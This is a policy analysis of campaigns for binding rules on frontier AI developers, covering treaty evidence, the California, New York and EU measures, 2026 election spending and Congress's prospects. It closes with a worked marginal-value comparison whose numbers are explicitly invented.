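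*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, covers treaties in six fields: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters, security, and trade and finance. It reports that only those on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. In the other fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature associated with success. Complaint, oversight and transparency mechanisms made no measurable difference. The Council of Europe's convention on AI relies on reports to a conference, so it lacks the kind of enforcement associated with success.

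The effects were largest when countries signed, much smaller when they ratified, and absent when the treaty entered into force. The researchers infer that negotiation itself changes behaviour. Alternatively, governments may sign treaties when they already plan to change.

The review's method limits what its results imply for AI in two ways. To compare studies of such different subjects, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). An effect of 10 with a standard error of 5 scores 2, while an effect of 2 with a standard error of 0.5 scores 4. A low score can therefore result from poor data rather than an ineffective treaty, and data on security treaties are often poor. The review also excludes agreements between only two countries, and a first agreement between the US and China would probably take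 that form.

### Treaties with and without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people in 1979, and Moscow blamed tainted meat until 1992. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a recent legal article, says that consensus on new obligations under the convention is likely to be difficult.

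The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In its first 50 years in force, only North Korea withdrew, and no country produced a nuclear weapon while under the treaty's safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. However, Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

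Statistical studies reach different conclusions about how much the treaty has reduced proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 studies, of which six link the treaty to less proliferation and seven find mixed results or no effect. In the most careful of these, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared countries that were similar in other respects, including how likely they were to ratify. They estimated a 6.65% chance each year that a non-member would pursue nuclear weapons, against 1.14% for a member. If those rates stayed constant for 20 years, the chance of pursuing them at some point would be about 75% for a non-member and 21% for a member. But a government that wants a bomb has strong reason to hide it, so no statistical model can fully separate the treaty's effect from that of existing differences between countries that join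 and those that don't.

Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and enrichment plants, which are rare and hard to conceal, but the equipment that makes a biological weapon can also make a vaccine. An AI treaty based on counting advanced chips, like MIRI's draft, would be closer to the nuclear case, while a ban on dangerous research or model capabilities would be closer to the biological one. Even a chip-based treaty would be harder to enforce than nuclear controls, because a trained model, unlike a warhead, can be copied in minutes.

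### Leaving a treaty

The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty on 2 August 2019. Under the 1987 treaty, Washington and Moscow destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and inspected each other's sites until 2001. Washington accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014, and Russia denied it. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which was building many missiles with the banned ranges. President Trump gave the required six months' notice, and Congress did not vote on the withdrawal.

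Both reasons could apply to an AI agreement, because each side would suspect the other of secret training runs and worry about countries outside the agreement. Treaties can also expire. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ended in February 2026, and Trump declined a Russian proposal to respect its central limits for another year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. A statute that implements a treaty is harder to remove, because it normally stays in force until the legislature repeals it. Duties on laboratories would therefore last longer if Congress also wrote them into American law.

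### What a few chosen cases can prove

Famous precedents are a biased sample, because laws become famous partly by spreading. Illinois's biometric privacy law of 2008, which lets people sue companies that collect their fingerprints or face scans without consent, spread less widely than breach notification laws. Over the next decade only Texas and Washington passed similar laws, and both left out the individual right to sue.

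CNIL (2025), a paper from the French data protection authority, sets out the conditions for a valid study of a regulation's effects. The policy must be mature enough to have had its full effect, and researchers need a counterfactual, meaning evidence of what would have happened without it. No frontier law is mature enough yet, and most of the precedents, including California's breach law, lack a counterfactual.

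A single case can show that a kind of regulation is possible, but not how often such efforts succeed. Breach notification laws show that states can create a nationwide rule without Congress, and nuclear inspections show that rival governments sometimes admit foreign inspectors. Collecting more cases would help with state laws, since there are thousands to compare, but much less with arms control. Only about ten countries have ever built a nuclear weapon, and even with the complete record, researchers disagree about how to classify one or two of them.

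## What campaigns have achieved and where further effort counts

Advocates have campaigned for binding duties on frontier developers since early 2024. They have won disclosure duties in three American states and helped write a detailed Code of Practice in Europe. But they have twice failed to make it illegal to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

### California: SB 1047 and SB 53

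State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 with the backing of several advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The bill applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

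OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democratic members of Congress from California. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for changes, and in August Wiener accepted many of them, dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the Attorney General's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

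Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. That was probably not the decisive objection, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same computing threshold. SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on release, shutdown duty and yearly audit. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 still required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September, the month Anthropic endorsed the bill.

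Advocates also made gains with SB 53. SB 1047 would mostly have allowed fines only after harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for failing to produce a required document. SB 53 also gives the state summaries of the risk from developers' internal use of their models. It is uncertain whether the campaign for SB 1047 caused SB 53, but the link is fairly direct, since the veto of SB 1047 led to a working group whose report led to SB 53. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders, which made its recommendations harder for other opponents to dismiss.

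### New York's RAISE Act

Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote the RAISE Act, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign it. Her office and the legislature negotiated a rewrite based largely on SB 53, while technology investors and trade groups pressed her to weaken or reject the bill. She signed it in December, days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws.

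| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum first fine | 10% of the cost of training computation, so at least $10 million | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

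New York's advocates therefore lost the ban and nine tenths of the maximum fine, but kept the short deadline. The negotiation also added DIGIT, the office with power to make rules. That office may matter more than the larger fine would have, because it can close some gaps in the statute by regulation, without the legislature having to pass a new act.

### Illinois, Connecticut and Utah

According to FPF, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the weeks before the first federal draft came out in June 2026. The bill requires a yearly audit, a provision that California's advocates had lost in September 2025.

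The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to the state laws as "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 into federal law and then preempt the states. This was a partial victory for advocates, because a company that had fought SB 1047 now accepted incident reports and even audits as a national standard, but the proposal would also prevent states from going further.

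Trade groups also lost in Connecticut, which passed a broad AI law, SB 5, in 2026. The Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it at a hearing in March and on 7 May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The clearest defeat was in Utah, where Doug Fiefia withdrew HB 286 after the White House wrote to Senate leaders opposing it, as Keith reports. The bill does not seem to have hurt him with Republican voters. He won his June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast, and in January he joins the chamber where the bill died. One primary is weak evidence of why people voted as they did, but other Republican legislators considering such a bill will have noticed the margin.

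### The drafting of the EU Code of Practice

In Brussels, advocates worked on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the AI Act had already called for. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Independent chairs wrote three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final version followed in July.

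The Code's first draft listed six systemic risks. By the third draft, the chairs had cut the list to the four in the final Code and moved large-scale discrimination to an optional list. Rights groups protested, and Reporters Without Borders left the process. They won a small concession in the final Code, which mentions fundamental rights in its duty to look for further risks. The chairs also removed automated AI research from the main list. It remains among the capabilities that a company should consider, but a signatory doesn't have to assess it as a risk in its own right.

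Groups worried about catastrophic risk did better. The final text kept outside evaluation, with two exceptions, although Google and Meta had argued that it went beyond the Act. These groups had an advantage campaigners rarely have, because Bengio, one of the best-known supporters of SB 1047, was a chair of the group that wrote the safety chapter. The companies had advantages too. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in April 2025 that model providers got their own workshops with the chairs, while civil society had far less access.

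### Lobbying in Brussels and Washington

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated in October 2025 that digital companies spend €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions, up a third from €113 million in 2023. In Washington, Meta disclosed $24.4 million of federal lobbying in 2024, OpenAI $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. These sums cover all subjects, including privacy and taxes, so the share spent on catastrophic risk is unknown. But they show that AI policy groups in Brussels and Washington face companies that can keep staff working on the same legislation for years.

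### Election money in 2026

Most of the AI money in American politics now goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominate, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Meta also set up its own committees for state elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
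| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) identifies the backers, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when the NDTV Profit report appeared, and the figure for Public First comes from the group itself. A tracker that Stan cites gives a figure of $79 million, but it covers only House and Senate seats.

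The industry network's better win rate means little, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win. Only 5% of the committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Leading the Future did badly where it took a risk. Stan reports that two linked committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat in a state that usually elects Republicans.

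The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Together that was about a fifth of what the two networks spent in the whole cycle. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money, if it had any effect, mainly influenced which of two sympathetic candidates won the seat. Leading the Future may have wanted to warn legislators elsewhere that writing a frontier law would endanger their careers, but it is hard to tell whether the warning deterred anyone. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that future candidates would avoid the subject.

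The victory also drove away some of the industry's donors. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. It plans to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

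Public First's most useful result is probably the election of Wiener and of Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI Act. Wiener might have won his strongly Democratic district without help, but Congress will now have a member who has already negotiated a frontier law with the AI labs. The industry can rely less on the candidates it supported than one would expect from the totals. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then publicly supported state AI regulation.

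The AI industry's political spending also has to achieve less than the cryptocurrency industry's did. The cryptocurrency industry, whose 2024 spending was the model for both networks, wanted Congress to pass a bill, and got one on digital currencies in 2025. An AI company that prefers light rules is content if Congress passes nothing, provided the states do not act. That is easier to achieve because a determined minority in the Senate can block a bill even if a majority supports it.

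### What the midterms changed in Congress

When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, where 218 is a majority. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries is set to become Speaker, and his party will control the committees that took no action on the FRONTIER Act. The House could then pass some form of frontier AI bill without Republican votes.

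The election has greatly raised the chance of a House vote, but it has raised the chance of a law much less because a law is much harder to pass. To reach 60 votes in the Senate, the bill would need every Democrat and four Republicans. President Trump can veto whatever passes, and his term lasts until 20 January 2029, after this Congress has ended. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers. If every member voted, supporters would need every Democrat plus 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

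One way round the veto is to attach a frontier provision to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him. Lawmakers are already trying to add chip export controls to this year's bill. A short rule on incident reports would fit into next year's bill more easily than a licensing system for verifiers.

Voters gave legislators a reason to act on AI, though perhaps not on catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. NDTV Profit reports that two thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. But Stan notes that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same night, so a legislator can please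 these voters by opposing data centers without addressing risks such as the theft of model weights.

Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one wing that favours compromise and another that wants sweeping regulation, and reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the June draft. Axios predicted in June that if the party won the House, its own framework would probably replace the bipartisan deal. Rival proposals have since appeared. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists. Crowell & Moring also list Representative Ro Khanna's plan to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement and Senator Mark Warner's plan for federal testing of models. These proposals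 could make the FRONTIER Act look moderate to Republicans, or they could divide the votes and committee time it needs.

### A possible split between Trahan and Obernolte

The June draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner. According to Capitol Releases, Trahan and Obernolte took comments for seven weeks, narrowed the preemption clause and gained supporters such as Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group. The bill began with five cosponsors and had 11 by mid-November. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that the bill would displace state laws immediately, while the private verification market would take years to build, and that it would leave release decisions to developers.

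Trahan's November outline includes a federal floor, which answers the objection about state law. This is the largest concession advocates have won in Washington, though the bill has not passed. It may also lose them the bill's Republican support, because Obernolte's main argument has always been uniformity, which a floor would not give companies. "You don't want to have 50 different state requirements for every single product", he told the Los Angeles Times in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, shortly after introducing the bill.

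If Trahan goes ahead alone, her bill will pass the House more easily, but it will reach the Senate without a Republican author to reassure the four senators it needs. Trump, whose White House has asked Congress for a light national standard, would also have less reason to sign it. If she restores the ceiling, she could lose the support of state legislators, the advocates who back them and much of her own party.

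A compromise is possible on incident reports, where California and New York have already agreed to defer to federal rules. Congress could create a single reporting channel and set only minimum standards for audits and frameworks, which states could exceed. Companies would then have uniform rules for incident reporting, the duty with the tightest deadlines. Obernolte has not said publicly whether that would satisfy him.

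### Where to concentrate

Supporters of a federal law argue that only Congress can create emergency powers over every American laboratory and spare companies a patchwork of state laws. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, uses the 60-vote rule to argue for a "broad coalition". Advocates can agree with their opponent on that, but a coalition broad enough to include Trump and Leading the Future's allies would probably insist on preempting state laws. Advocates could spend two years and most of their money exchanging three working state laws for a federal system that does not yet have a budget.

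The main argument for pursuing state laws is speed. Lau and colleagues expect states to move faster than Congress, and the elections helped, since Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. However, a fourth copy of SB 53 would add hardly any reach, and federal preemption could remove all four laws at once. These objections are weaker when a state goes further than the others, as Illinois did with its audit requirement.

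The published argument for focusing on Europe is Siegmann and Anderljung's, that large companies would apply parts of the AI Act worldwide. A simpler argument is that the Commission already has strong powers, so campaigners would not have to persuade a legislature. But the Act is already law, and the remaining gains are mostly in the Commission's staffing, technical skill and willingness to use its powers against American companies during a trade dispute. Outside campaigners can influence these only indirectly, and the Act's research exclusion would remain.

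MIRI and the signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines prefer an international agreement because a national law cannot stop a laboratory in another country. A treaty that included China would reach further than any other route. But MIRI concedes that the political will is missing, and the need for domestic statutes gives treaty advocates some reason to work on national laws first. They can reply that unless someone prepares a verifiable agreement now, none will be ready when a serious accident makes governments want one.

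### The value of one more effort

Marginal value is the difference that additional effort makes. It can be written as

marginal value = Δp × S × R × D

where Δp is the rise in the probability that a duty takes effect, S is its strength, R is its reach and D is the number of years it is likely to last. Strength and reach run from 0 to 1, so the result is a number of years of perfect regulation of every leading laboratory. If a law has the same chance of being lost each year, its expected duration is one divided by that chance. A one-in-four risk each year gives four years.

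Suppose an organisation with $5 million could either press California to add yearly audits and reports of stolen weights to SB 53, or campaign for the FRONTIER Act with Trahan's federal floor. Every number below is invented.

| | Stronger Californian law | Federal law with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in probability | 10 points (30% to 40%) | 1 point (10% to 11%) |
| Added strength | 0.15 | 0.5 |
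| Reach | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected duration | 4 years | 8 years |
| Marginal value | 0.036 | 0.024 |

Spending $5 million in California yields the equivalent of about 13 days of perfect regulation, compared with nine for the federal law. The federal law would be over three times as strong and last twice as long, but the same money would do much less to bring it about.

The ranking depends mostly on how much the money would raise the probability of a federal law. At 1.5 percentage points the two options would be equal, and at 2 points the federal law would be well ahead, at 0.048. Nobody can measure a half-point difference in that probability. The 2026 record doesn't help much, since $15 million failed to elect one candidate in one district and no one knows how close it came.

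Duration can also reverse the ranking. If Congress seemed likely to pass a ceiling soon, and the Californian amendment was expected to last only two years, the amendment's value would fall to 0.018. Reach makes no difference here because both laws cover the same laboratories, but it would matter in a comparison with a treaty.

A ceiling also changes the federal column. If the federal law displaced state duties worth 0.2 that would otherwise have lasted as long, its added strength would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 and its value to 0.014. To make up for that, the ceiling would have to raise Δp by more than two thirds, from 1 point to about 1.7. Advocates who would trade state laws for Republican votes are in effect claiming that the ceiling would raise Δp by that much.

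Laws that take effect later are worth less to people who expect the greatest danger within a few years. If only the years before 2031 count, and the Californian amendment starts in January 2028 and the federal law in January 2029, the values are about 0.021 for the Californian option and 0.006 for the federal one. The two would be equal only if the money raised the probability of the federal law by 3.7 percentage points.

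The formula leaves out how campaigns affect one another. A California audit law might give Congress a model to copy, as SB 53 did, or it might push companies to lobby harder for preemption. The formula also treats $5 million as worth the same to every campaign. After the New York primary, another large gift to a congressional race probably buys less than the first few full-time lawyers working on a state agency's rules.

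### Decisions in 2027 and 2028

| Date | Decision | What advocates could try to change |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | New York's new office can make rules under the RAISE Act | Whether companies must report more, such as stolen weights |
| From 3 January 2027 | The new Congress takes up AI bills, all of which need reintroduction | Which bill leads, and whether it sets a floor or a ceiling |
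| Mid-January 2027 | The British government's reply to the Commons committee is due | A commitment to a bill in the next session |
| 19 January to 5 March 2027 | Utah's legislative session | Whether Fiefia's bill passes the Senate |
| By 31 May 2027 | Illinois's spring session ends | Whether legislators delay or weaken the audits due in 2028 |
| Summer 2027 | The Code of Practice reaches two years, when the Commission expects to review it | The exceptions to outside evaluation, and the treatment of automated AI research |
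| September 2027 | California's legislature finishes its work for the year | Audits, and a wider definition of an incident |
| Autumn 2027 | Congress writes the next defence bill | A federal incident report, or a preemption clause |
| November 2027 | The G20 considers the Manchester Compact | Whether governments promise to write its principles into national law |
| By the end of 2027 | EU institutions settle the budget for 2028 to 2034 | Money for the AI Office's technical staff |
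| By 1 January 2028 | California publishes its criteria for verification organizations | How independent of the laboratories the verifiers must be |
| By 2 August 2028 | The Commission evaluates whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources | The Office's staff and its authority before a model's release |
| 7 November 2028 | Elections for President and Congress | Who can veto a frontier law in 2029 |

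Most of the money goes to elections and bills in Congress. Few outsiders take part when an agency writes rules or criteria, so a small group with technical knowledge can have more influence there, whether it supports or opposes regulation. For instance, the working groups that advise California on its verifiers will have places for AI safety experts as well as company engineers.
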